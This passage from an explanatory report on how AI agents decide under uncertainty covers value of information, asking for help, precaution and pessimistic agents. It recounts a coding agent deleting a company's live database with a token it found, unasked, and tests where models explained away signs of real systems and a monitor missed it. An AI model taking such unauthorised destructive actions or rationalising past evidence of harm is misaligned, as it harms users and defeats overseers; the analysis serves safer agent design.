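2. Did the other option also have the better prospects by that principle, before anyone knew the result?

Because of the second question, a reasonable choice isn't faulted just for turning out badly. An option's acceptability is 1 minus the total probability of its defeated outcomes, and the program picks the option with the highest acceptability.

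The main example is a university library system. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system's records show that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. The system can recommend the book, which would mean using the other students' data, or make no recommendation. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so recommending it raises the overall chance from 30% to 54%. There is a 5% chance that the other students find out.

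If passing is all that matters, the system recommends the book. A student who fails after the recommendation has no complaint, since the system chose the better chance. A student who fails without it does, and that happens 70% of the time, so keeping quiet has an acceptability of only 0.3. (The paper gives the probability of this failure as 0.3 in one place, but its other figures imply 0.7.)

If the other students' discovery is five times as bad as a pass is good, recommending the book is worth 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29. That is just below the 0.3 for keeping quiet, so the system keeps quiet.

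Finally, Kolker and colleagues went back to counting only the pass and added a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so none of its outcomes is defensible and its acceptability is 0. Keeping quiet still scores 0.3 because the student has a complaint after failing. The system therefore chooses to keep quiet. Both options are open to objection, and the program can report the objection to each.

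### How much this adds to expected utility

When the only principle is to maximise a single measure of utility, this program always selects the option with the highest expected utility. No other option can defeat it, because a successful attack has to come from an option with better prospects. Every other option has at least one outcome that the best option could have improved on. The program selects differently only when a designer adds another principle or ranks some kinds of value above others.

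Its score also ignores how bad a defeated outcome is. Suppose the storage agent combines expected utility with a rule against harming customers. Options A and B each have a 2% chance of breaking the rule and are defensible the rest of the time, so they tie at 0.98, even though the harm from A is destroyed data and the harm from B is a temporary loss of access. Options C and D score 0 because B had better prospects and usually turns out better. If the designer instead writes a rule against permanent loss, B scores 1 and ranks first. The moral rules used with this method therefore need to reflect severity.

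In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extended the method from single actions to plans with many steps. The designer can rank moral theories or treat them as equals, and can set a budget for the cost of reaching an ordinary goal. The researchers note that without a budget, an ethical investment program might give to charity until its owner went bankrupt.

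The planner was tested on a standard dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before more arrives. His neighbour Carla has some, but taking it without permission puts her at risk. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is the sum of the probabilities of indefensible outcomes, with an outcome counted again for each successful objection to it.

| What the planner considers | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
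|---|---|---|
| Both lives, ranked equally | Takes the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's life ahead of Carla's | Takes the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's life ahead of Hal's | Waits at home | 0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Takes the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's life and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ahead of Carla's life | Takes it and leaves as much money as possible | 0.147 |

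A score of 0 means that no objection remains after applying the designer's ranking, so the choice of ranking has settled the dilemma. Someone may still be likely to die. The last two rows also use different rankings for Carla's life, so compensation may not account for the whole drop from 0.237 to 0.147.

The planner took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

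### The case for expected utility

Defenders of expected utility can reply that these objections apply to a crude version of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the utility of an outcome can represent how strong the reasons are for choosing it, including reasons that depend on who acts and how, rather than its total welfare. A designer can give a lower utility to a death imposed on an unwilling person, or to a harm to someone who gained nothing. A utility function can also build in caution, as exponential utility does.

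They can also point out that sparing the repairman in the gas leak adds about nine expected deaths. A manager who counts the unfairness as part of the utility would have to treat the repairman's death as more than 11 times as bad as a neighbour's before releasing the gas became the better choice. This comparison makes Hansson's example less persuasive, although he claims only that refusing to send the repairman can be rational.

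A more formal defence starts from expected utility, which follows from a few conditions that each look reasonable. One is that if an agent should choose an option whether or not some event happens, and can't influence the event, it should choose that option before finding out. The economist John Harsanyi added the conditions that an agent should treat people impartially and should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects. He showed that, for a fixed population, expected utility and these two conditions lead to a form of utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. Anyone who rejects the sum therefore has to reject at least one of the conditions. Hansson would presumably say that these conditions leave out rights and consent.

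The reply works as a defence of the theory, but it helps a designer less. If utility can include fairness, consent and caution, the formula can fit almost any of the judgements above, but somebody still has to put numbers on those values. A designer who enters only money and downtime will get the crude version of the theory that Hansson criticises.

### The people in the storage example

The storage agent now records who is affected by each option. These details are again invented.

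| Option | Who could be harmed | Have they agreed to the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A: Delete the volume | Customers, who lose data permanently | No |
| B: Archive now, delete in a week | Customers, who lose access for a while | Yes, their contract allows short interruptions |
| C: Compress log files | Staff who use the program that reads the logs | No |
| D: Ask the owner and wait | The team waiting for the nightly job | Yes, they set the agent up to ask |

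The contract makes B easier to defend, provided customers get something fair in return, such as a cheaper service. The contract wouldn't cover A. Asking the owner first is considerate, but the owner can't consent to data loss on the customers' behalf.

If the company sets one policy for all its agents, it has good reason to choose B and accept an occasional interruption. But it should first check whether all the agents use the same test for an "old-looking" volume. If they do, one flaw in that test could cut off thousands of customers in the same week.

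## Recognising ignorance and reducing it before acting

The storage agent's choice depends heavily on the 2% chance that the volume is live. That figure comes from other volumes, so the agent could look for better evidence about this one, for example by checking which programs use it or asking someone who knows. But it first has to recognise what it doesn't know. Finding out whether the volume is live won't tell it whether the delete command also removes the backups.

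### Kinds of missing knowledge

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, argue that a single set of probabilities can't represent everything a decision-maker doesn't know. They distinguish these kinds of uncertainty:

- **State uncertainty** is not knowing which of several possible situations is the real one. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. The cook does know what will happen in either case if it goes into the bowl.
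- **Option uncertainty** is not knowing what an option would do, even in a known situation. An umbrella may not keep its owner dry in the rain, because it might have holes or the wind might blow it inside out.
- **State-space uncertainty** is not knowing what the possible situations are. Bradley and Drechsler's example is the tsunami and nuclear meltdown in Japan, which most people would have left out of their plans.
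- **Ethical uncertainty** is not knowing how much an outcome matters. For the storage agent, this concerns the costs it assigned to each harm.

Each kind of uncertainty can be mild or severe, depending on how much relevant information the agent has. An agent can convert one kind into another, but Bradley and Drechsler argue that the remaining uncertainty is then more severe. Someone unsure about the umbrella could list more detailed situations, with separate entries for strong wind and a torn umbrella, but would then need a probability for each. An agent worried about situations it has missed could add an entry for "anything else", but it would have no basis for assigning that entry a probability and would not know what its options would lead to in those situations. The entry is a useful reminder that the list may be incomplete, but giving it a probability of 1% would only make the table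 look more complete than it is.

### Outcomes and options nobody thought of

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss unawareness, which they call limited awareness. They imagine a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep paying people to uproot it. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. She overlooks the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself, and she also overlooks other options, such as a targeted chemical. A better estimate of the moth's appetite for cactus would not reveal either omission. (When Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, it did destroy the cactus, but some other introduced species turned out badly.)

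Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility only if the agent could take it into account now, without more evidence or reflection. Somebody who knows about a danger but has momentarily forgotten it therefore counts as unaware. This may describe some of the language models that Tang and colleagues tested, which could identify a risk when asked about it in general terms but often ignored it while working.

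An agent can't list the things it hasn't thought of. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which situations tend to surprise them, and can expect to discover something new without knowing what it will be. New technologies, for instance, often have unforeseen effects. A software agent could likewise expect surprises the first time it uses an unfamiliar tool.

Some possible warning signs for the storage agent are:

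| What the agent doesn't know | Example | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which situation it is in | Whether the volume is live | It has inferred this from the volume's age and checked nothing else |
| What an option would do | Whether deletion also removes the backups | Two models predict different results |
| Which situations are possible | A court has ordered the company to keep the data | The volume has a label that appears nowhere in past records |
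| Which options exist | The company could rent more space for a night | Every option on the list has a serious drawback |

None of these signs is reliable. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to check, but agreement is weaker evidence, since models with similar training may make the same mistake. Unfamiliar inputs can be harmless. Unverified assumptions are probably the most useful sign, because the agent can search for them. It can list what would have to be true for an option to be safe, and note whether it has observed or only inferred each item.

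### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026).

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, a code that lets software use another service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which Crane says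 took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It listed two checks that it had not made:

- It had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume.
- It had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments.

This explanation is weaker evidence than a record of the agent's reasoning at the time. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a language model generates such explanations from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and may produce what the user seems to want. But the main facts don't depend on it, because Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

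In Bradley and Drechsler's terms, the agent was uncertain about the state because it didn't know which systems used the volume, and about the option because it didn't know how far the deletion would reach. Its explanation doesn't mention the backups, so it may never have considered them. It had at least one safer option, which was to ask Crane about the credentials.

The two companies' accounts differ on some points. Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed the backups too, leaving only a three-month-old copy, and that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also said that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies off-site. Both companies had reasons to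 blame someone else. Crane's post also predates the data's recovery, which Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. An agent that had seen only the website could reasonably have assumed that a deletion by direct command could also be undone, which is another case of option uncertainty. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the same delay to direct commands.

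### Evidence that the agent explains away

PocketOS's agent apparently didn't look for the evidence it needed. An agent can also have the evidence and misread it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of security tests in which its models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. The models tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real.

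Anthropic took the outputs that one model had seen during its test and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the test, the original model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. But it often did, and it described what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of its steps.

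Noticing the doubt didn't always help either. When the model admitted that it might be causing real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made it more likely to mention the possibility but did not clearly change its actions. It usually stopped only when a message stated outright that a system was real.

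Anthropic suspects that the model kept going because of the steps it had already taken. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems made a related mistake by accepting the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it raised no alarm.

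A designer can therefore give the assessor the raw evidence without the agent's interpretation, and repeat important limits just before a risky action. These tests were unusual because the models had instructions to attack a target, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. Still, the storage agent could make a similar mistake. After calling the volume old, it might interpret a recent write as an automatic backup instead of a sign that customers were using the volume.

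### What a check is worth

Checking takes time, and an agent that checked everything would never finish. Decision theorists handle this by calculating the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966:

value of information = expected value of choosing after the answer − expected value of choosing now

Suppose the storage agent can run a check that always reveals whether the volume is live, at a cost of 0.5 on its benefit scale. Without the check, its best option by expected value is B (archive now, delete in a week), which scores 7.6. With the check, there are two possibilities:

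- There is a 98% chance that the volume is not live. The agent can then safely delete it (option A) and gain 10.
- There is a 2% chance that it is live. Deleting it would then score −990 and archiving it −12, so the agent compresses the log files instead (option C), which scores 4.5.

With the check, the expected value is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 4.5 = 9.89, or 9.39 after deducting 0.5 for running it. The agent should run the check, and this would remain true for any deduction below 2.29.

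Now suppose that the check wrongly clears one live volume in ten, though it never raises a false alarm. Of every 1,000 volumes, 980 are not live and pass, 18 are live and fail, and 2 are live but pass. If the agent deletes every volume that passes, the expected value is:

0.98 × 10 + 0.018 × 4.5 + 0.002 × (−990) = 7.90

After the cost of the check, this comes to 7.40, which is slightly worse than archiving the volume without checking. The two missed volumes in 1,000 remove nearly all the benefit of checking. At this cost, the check is worth running only if it misses fewer than about 9% of live volumes.

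A more cautious agent could reach a different conclusion about the same flawed check. If it scores options by the average of their worst 5% of outcomes, its best choice without a check is to ask the owner (option D), which scores 3. Running the check, then archiving the volume after a pass or compressing the logs after a fail, scores about 5.4. The flawed check is therefore worth running for this agent, provided it doesn't treat a pass as permission to delete.

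Information has no value in this calculation if it can't change the choice. For example, the agent might wonder whether any program reads the log files. Even if none does, compressing them scores only 5, which is less than 7.6, so an agent using expected value shouldn't spend effort finding out.

The calculation also depends on the agent's own probabilities, so overconfidence can make a useful check look pointless. If the storage agent believed the chance of live data was only 1 in 10,000, it would value the perfect check at about 0.1 and delete the volume without running the check. The formula can't put a value on discovering something the agent has never considered. This is a reason to require some checks before any irreversible action, whatever value the calculation gives them.

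### Robots that ask for help

Instead of running a check, an agent can ask a person. An early system for deciding when to do so is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built for robots that plan with a language model. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot decides whether to ask as follows:

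1. The language model suggests four possible actions. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each action a score for how likely it is to be the right one.
3. The system keeps every action whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain options and the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and it had scored 0.93, the robot would have used it without asking.

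To control how often the robot succeeds, Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration, the method DreamGuard uses to limit false alarms. They labelled the right action in 400 example situations. For a success rate of 90%, they set the threshold so that the right action reaches it in about 90% of those situations. The robot will then succeed that often on average, as long as new situations resemble the examples and people answer its questions correctly. If the model's scores are poor, more actions reach the threshold and the robot asks for help more often. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

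The fifth option, "an option not listed here", gives the robot a limited way to deal with unawareness. If this option is correct and remains in the set, the person can supply the missing action. But it remains only if the model gives it a high enough score, which the model may not do if its own suggestions look plausible.

KnowNo also treats all failures alike, so heating the wrong plastic bowl counts the same as starting a fire with the metal one. For the storage agent, deleting the volume is better than archiving it only if fewer than about 1 in 500 such deletions would destroy live data. With 400 examples, KnowNo's method couldn't guarantee a failure rate that low except by keeping every action as an option, so the agent would have to ask every time.

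### Weighing a question against its cost

More recent systems take the stakes into account by estimating the value of each question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the expected benefit of an answer with the effort it demands from the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules, including confidence thresholds. Its advantage was largest where questions demanded a lot of effort.

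Asking fewer questions can give better results. The system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) simulates how much better it could act with an answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On one test of assistance tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It also did around 6% better than an agent that always asked.

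With the same system, asking first often had no advantage when users could correct the result afterwards. That makes sense for a draft email that the user will read before sending, but it wouldn't apply to deleting a volume, because a correction would come too late.

Many agents are still poor at judging when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Its score combines the share of the agent's questions that are relevant (precision) with the share of the problems that it asks about (recall):

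score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five problems, an agent that asks ten questions and identifies four of them has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.53. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest scores 0.33. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking constantly or by guessing silently. When the leading models had to decide whether to ask, they recovered only a fraction of the performance they achieved with full information. Training a smaller model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over to another type of task.

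### When to ask

A single check at the start of a task will miss some of these problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to act and when to hold back, using 263 pairs of tasks. In 37% of the pairs, the reason to hold back appears only after the agent has started using its tools. The PocketOS agent was also partway through a task when it hit the credential problem. An agent therefore needs to reconsider whether to ask whenever it learns something important, and especially before a step it can't undo.

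People aren't always available, either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes agents that have to find the cheapest supplier able to meet a deadline they don't know. They can ask the person who set the task, or search documents that may not contain the answer. They can also do work that doesn't depend on the deadline, such as calculating each supplier's total cost. The storage agent could similarly send its question to the owner early and look for other space while it waits.

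Each question also takes some of the owner's attention. If 2% of volumes are live, the storage agent would ask about 50 volumes for every live one. After dozens of false alarms, an owner might start approving deletions without looking, a habit that a later section covers. By the earlier calculation, if each question counts as a loss of 0.5 and the agent deletes whatever the owner approves, asking becomes worse than archiving without asking once the owner misses more than about 9% of live volumes. The agent can slow this decline in attention by asking only when the answer could change its choice, and by including the evidence the owner needs, such as the date of the last write and the programs that use the volume.

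### Holding back when confidence is low

An agent that can't get an answer may be able to use a simpler method or decline to decide. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent that estimates how many people were in a room from a smart building's data. The agent accepts a trained classifier's prediction if the classifier's confidence is high. If confidence is low, perhaps because some sensors have failed, the agent applies written rules to the remaining sensor data. If this method is also too unreliable, the agent can decline to give an estimate. It also records how it reached each decision so an investigator can check it later.

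Deconto and colleagues deleted some of the sensor data and ran the system ten times. The agent intervened about 210 times per run and was right in roughly 75% of those cases. The rules were therefore often useful when data were missing, but the results don't show how much they improved on the classifier, which may already have been right in some of the same cases. Deconto and colleagues also count every intervention as correct or wrong, so their published results don't show how often the agent abstained or whether it abstained at the right times.

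Abstaining suits this agent because an investigator can work more safely with "unknown" than with a wrong answer. Abstaining is harder for an agent whose surroundings keep changing while it waits. The storage agent can easily decline to delete the volume because it has three other options, but if it declined all four, the disk would still be full when the nightly job started.

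## Choosing when the missing knowledge cannot be had

Now suppose the storage agent has no record of past volumes and can't check this one before the nightly job starts. The most it can defend is that the chance of live data lies between 0.1% and 20%. Options A and B then have a range of expected values:

| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A: Delete the volume | 9 | −190 |
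| B: Archive now, delete in a week | 7.98 | 4 |
| C: Compress log files | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| D: Ask the owner and wait | 3 | 3 |

C and D don't touch the volume, so their scores stay the same. A is the best option if the chance is below about 0.2%, B is best from there up to 17.5%, and C is best above that. The agent can't tell which range the chance falls in, so it needs a rule that works without a single probability.

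### Rules for a range of probabilities

Maximin, the most cautious of the usual rules, takes the option with the best worst case. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) describes a version for ranges of probabilities, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which takes the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected values here are −190, 4, 4.5 and 3, so the agent compresses the log files (C).

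If the agent could not set any bounds, even on the risk of compressing the logs, it would have to compare the worst possible outcomes. These are −990, −12, −5 and 3, so it would ask the owner (D). Even very wide bounds can therefore change the choice.

The best-known objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Here it leads the agent to choose C, which beats B by only 0.5 at the top of the range and loses by 3.48 at the bottom. The choice also depends on the upper bound, which may be little more than a guess. If the agent had set the bound at 17% instead of 20%, it would have chosen B under maximin.

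Minimax regret takes more of the range into account. An option's regret is the gap between its score and the score of the best option at the same probability. The agent finds the largest regret each option could have and picks the option for which this is smallest:

| Option | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 194.5 | 194.5 |
| B | 1.02 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| C | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
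| D | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |

The agent now archives the volume (B). The usual objection is that the result can depend on options the agent doesn't take. Suppose it thinks of a fifth option, worth 45 if the volume is live and nothing otherwise. At a 20% chance that the volume is live, this option has an expected value of 9, which raises B's largest regret to 5 and leaves C's at 4.5. The agent switches from B to C, although it has learned nothing new about either. This switch violates a condition Stewart lists, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options disappear.

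The Hurwicz criterion, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the best and worst cases:

score = *w* × best case + (1 − *w*) × worst case

A weight *w* of 0 gives maximin. The storage agent picks C if *w* is below about 12.6% and B if it is between there and about 99.5%. It picks A, which deletes the volume, only above that, where the worst case gets almost no weight. The main objection is that the evidence doesn't determine the weight. The rule also ignores what happens between the extremes, so it can't distinguish an option that is good across most of the range from one that is bad across most of it.

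The agent could avoid all these rules by using a single probability from the middle of the range, but the designer would have to choose how to define the middle. The arithmetic mean of the two bounds is about 10%, and their geometric mean is about 1.4%. B is the better option at both figures, but in a closer decision the designer's choice could change the result.

### The precautionary principle

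Governments face the same problem when they regulate a new chemical or technology. Many treaties since the 1980s appeal to the precautionary principle. It holds that people should take measures against a possible catastrophe for health or the environment even if scientists haven't fully established the cause (Boyer-Kassem, 2017, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*).

*Precautions & nature* argues that the strongest forms of the principle are incoherent. They are also hard to apply to the storage agent, because a rule against any step that creates a risk of harm would reject A, B and C, and perhaps D too, since it might delay a job that somebody depends on.

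Weaker versions need an exact statement before anyone can test them. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other reasonable conditions on choice. In the first version, an agent should prefer whichever option is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and should be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose that losing one customer's data and losing every customer's data both count as catastrophes:

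| | One customer loses data | All customers lose data |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 2% | 1% |
| Second plan | 1% | 2% |

The first plan is plainly better, because it makes the worse catastrophe less likely. But both plans have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the precautionary principle implies that the agent should be indifferent between them. A defender of precaution can avoid this conclusion by dropping the part of the principle about indifference, and Stewart accepts that some defenders would want to.

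Peterson's second theorem is harder to avoid. It uses a version of the principle that applies only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to cause one. The agent should then reject the riskier option. Peterson shows that this conflicts with the condition that a better chance of an ordinary benefit can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. For example, a company might reduce the chance of losing its data from 3% to 1% by closing its service for a month. If that difference is large enough for the principle to apply, the company has to close, however much the closure harms its customers.

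### Replies to the theorems

Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's original theorems assume too much. They require an agent that can rank any two events by likelihood and any two outcomes by value, but people usually appeal to precaution when they can't do either. Someone who thinks no amount of money makes up for a death will also reject the trade-off condition.

Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that each objection could be answered. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, was not persuaded, and doubted that anyone could rework the second theorem for outcomes with no common measure of value.

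In Stewart's reworked version, an agent holds a set of probabilities and treats one event as at least as likely as another only if that holds under every probability in the set. The storage agent can then tell that A and B are equally likely to affect live data. It can't rank that chance against the 5% chance that compressing the logs breaks a program, because its probabilities of affecting live data range from below 5% to above it.

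Stewart also replaces preferences with judgments only about which options are acceptable. An agent can find two options acceptable without judging them equally good, which leaves room for values it can't compare. Stewart weakens the trade-off condition too, requiring only one pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable, and the contradiction still follows. The philosopher Daniel Steel had objected that nobody could say without being arbitrary how much extra risk would exactly offset a benefit. Stewart's変 condition answers this objection because it doesn't require an exact offset.

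*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proved related results for two other formulations of the principle, which are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Boyer-Kassem's *Comment* draws on work about how groups combine their members' judgements to dispute how widely those results apply.

Stewart's version of the second theorem is almost obvious, because one of its two conditions never allows a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe and the other sometimes does. So a designer can't build in both conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that precaution is confused. A designer could still refuse all such trade-offs for one narrowly defined catastrophe and allow them elsewhere, provided the company accepts the possible downsides of refusing.

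### Precaution and trade-offs in turn

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. The agent first keeps every option that has the highest expected value at some probability in its range. It then applies Γ-maximin to those options. The storage agent keeps A, B and C, drops D because C always scores higher, and chooses C.

But the first step can discard a safe option. Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed 4 or bet on one side of a coin whose bias is completely unknown and win 10 if it is right. Whatever the bias, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least 5, so the agent discards the guaranteed 4. It then has to choose between two bets that might each be worth nothing.

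Paul Bartha and colleagues, whose work Stewart discusses, reverse the order, so their agent avoids catastrophe first and then maximises expected utility. If permanent loss of customer data counts as a catastrophe, the storage agent rejects A immediately. It still needs another rule to choose between B and C, since their ranking depends on the unknown probability.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

A range from 0.1% to 20% covers only the harm the agent has thought of. A court order to keep the data, for instance, would make deletion harmful even if no customer used the volume. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, deal with this by adding "none of the above" to the list of outcomes. Their agent gives this entry a probability, like any other, and a utility that is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites it.

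The paper illustrates the model with two medicines. Each can succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has imagined, so there are nine possible combinations. The old medicine has been in use for years, and the agent is sure it has no unknown effects. The new one did better in trials.

In an invented example, the old medicine works 60% of the time. The new one works 75% of the time, fails 20% of the time and has an unknown effect the other 5%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6 and the new one has 0.75 + 0.05 × the utility of the unknown effect. The new medicine is better unless that utility is below −3, which is far worse than failure.

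Choices can reveal this kind of belief. A patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. That would be inconsistent if the patient considered only success and failure, but it makes sense if the patient is also worried about unknown side effects.

When the agent discovers a new outcome, the situations it could already describe keep their relative probabilities. If success was three times as likely as failure, it still is. The probability of further surprises can fall or rise. Explorers who mapped a region of the Earth had less left to discover, while discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had known to ask.

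This model gives every unknown outcome the same utility, whichever action leads to it. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) lets the utility vary with the action, because someone might expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare. The storage agent likewise has reason to expect worse surprises from permanent deletion than from compressing a file.

### What a belief about the unknown could rest on

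Karni and Vierø treat the probability of the unknown as the agent's own judgement and don't derive it from data. They do mention a rule from statistics, due to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

P(new kind) = 1 / (*N* + *t* + 1)

*N* is the number of observations so far and *t* is the number of kinds already known. An agent that had deleted 200 volumes and seen four kinds of result would put the chance of a fifth kind at 1/205, or about 0.5%.

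De Morgan's rule gives a starting point, but its estimate falls as the number of kinds of result already seen rises. If the same 200 deletions had produced 40 kinds of result, the estimate would fall to 1/241, even though an agent with that history has more reason to expect another surprise. The agent could instead count how often a past deletion led to something that wasn't on its list. Both methods need records, which the storage agent no longer has. With no observations and two outcomes on the list, De Morgan's rule gives 1/3, which depends only on the length of the list.

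The agent can at least test whether an unknown harm would change its decision. Suppose option B has an extra 0.5% chance of some unlisted harm. If the chance of live data is 0.1%, the loss from that harm would have to be about 700 before C became better than B. If the chance of live data is 10%, a loss of 300 would be enough. The agent can't know the loss from a harm it can't imagine, but it can use these thresholds to see how large that loss would have to be to change the decision.

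### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A different approach is to avoid anything unprecedented, so that nobody has to list the bad events or price them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a mathematical design for such an agent, which learns from rewards between 0 and 1:

1. The agent starts with a set of world models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world.
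2. It ranks the models and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fixed share, β, of the total probability.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of the models it has kept.
4. It follows the plan for which this lowest reward is highest.
5. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the action instead. It always does so if every plan has a worst case of zero, and it may also do so when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

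Suppose the agent has four models, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 17% and 3%. Deleting a volume earns 0.9 under the first two models and nothing under the other two. Compressing files earns 0.5 under all four. If β is 75%, the agent keeps only the first two models and deletes the volume. If β is 95%, it also keeps the third and compresses the files.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, such as deleting a volume without first checking which programs use it. One possible model is a copy of the true world model in which all rewards drop to zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the original and the copy predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the copy. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the copy among its models. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of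 zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the starting probability of the true model and *c* is the copy's starting probability as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 10%, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.999%.

The proof assumes that the agent initially assigns a probability above zero to both the true model and the mentor's way of choosing. It also assumes that real rewards stay above some small minimum. A program must be able to recognise the event from the agent's history and next action, within set limits on computing. The agent needs far more computing power than any real machine could supply, unless its set of models is very simple.

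Under these assumptions the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent does better than a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, because it learns to take the better action more than half the time. But they have no bound on how long any of this takes.

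The protection also covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once somebody has deleted a live volume and the rewards have continued, the evidence refutes the copy, and the theorem no longer covers a second deletion. The design doesn't distinguish harmful new actions from useful ones, so the agent may have to wait for the mentor to try a useful new action first.

### A bound on the probability of harm

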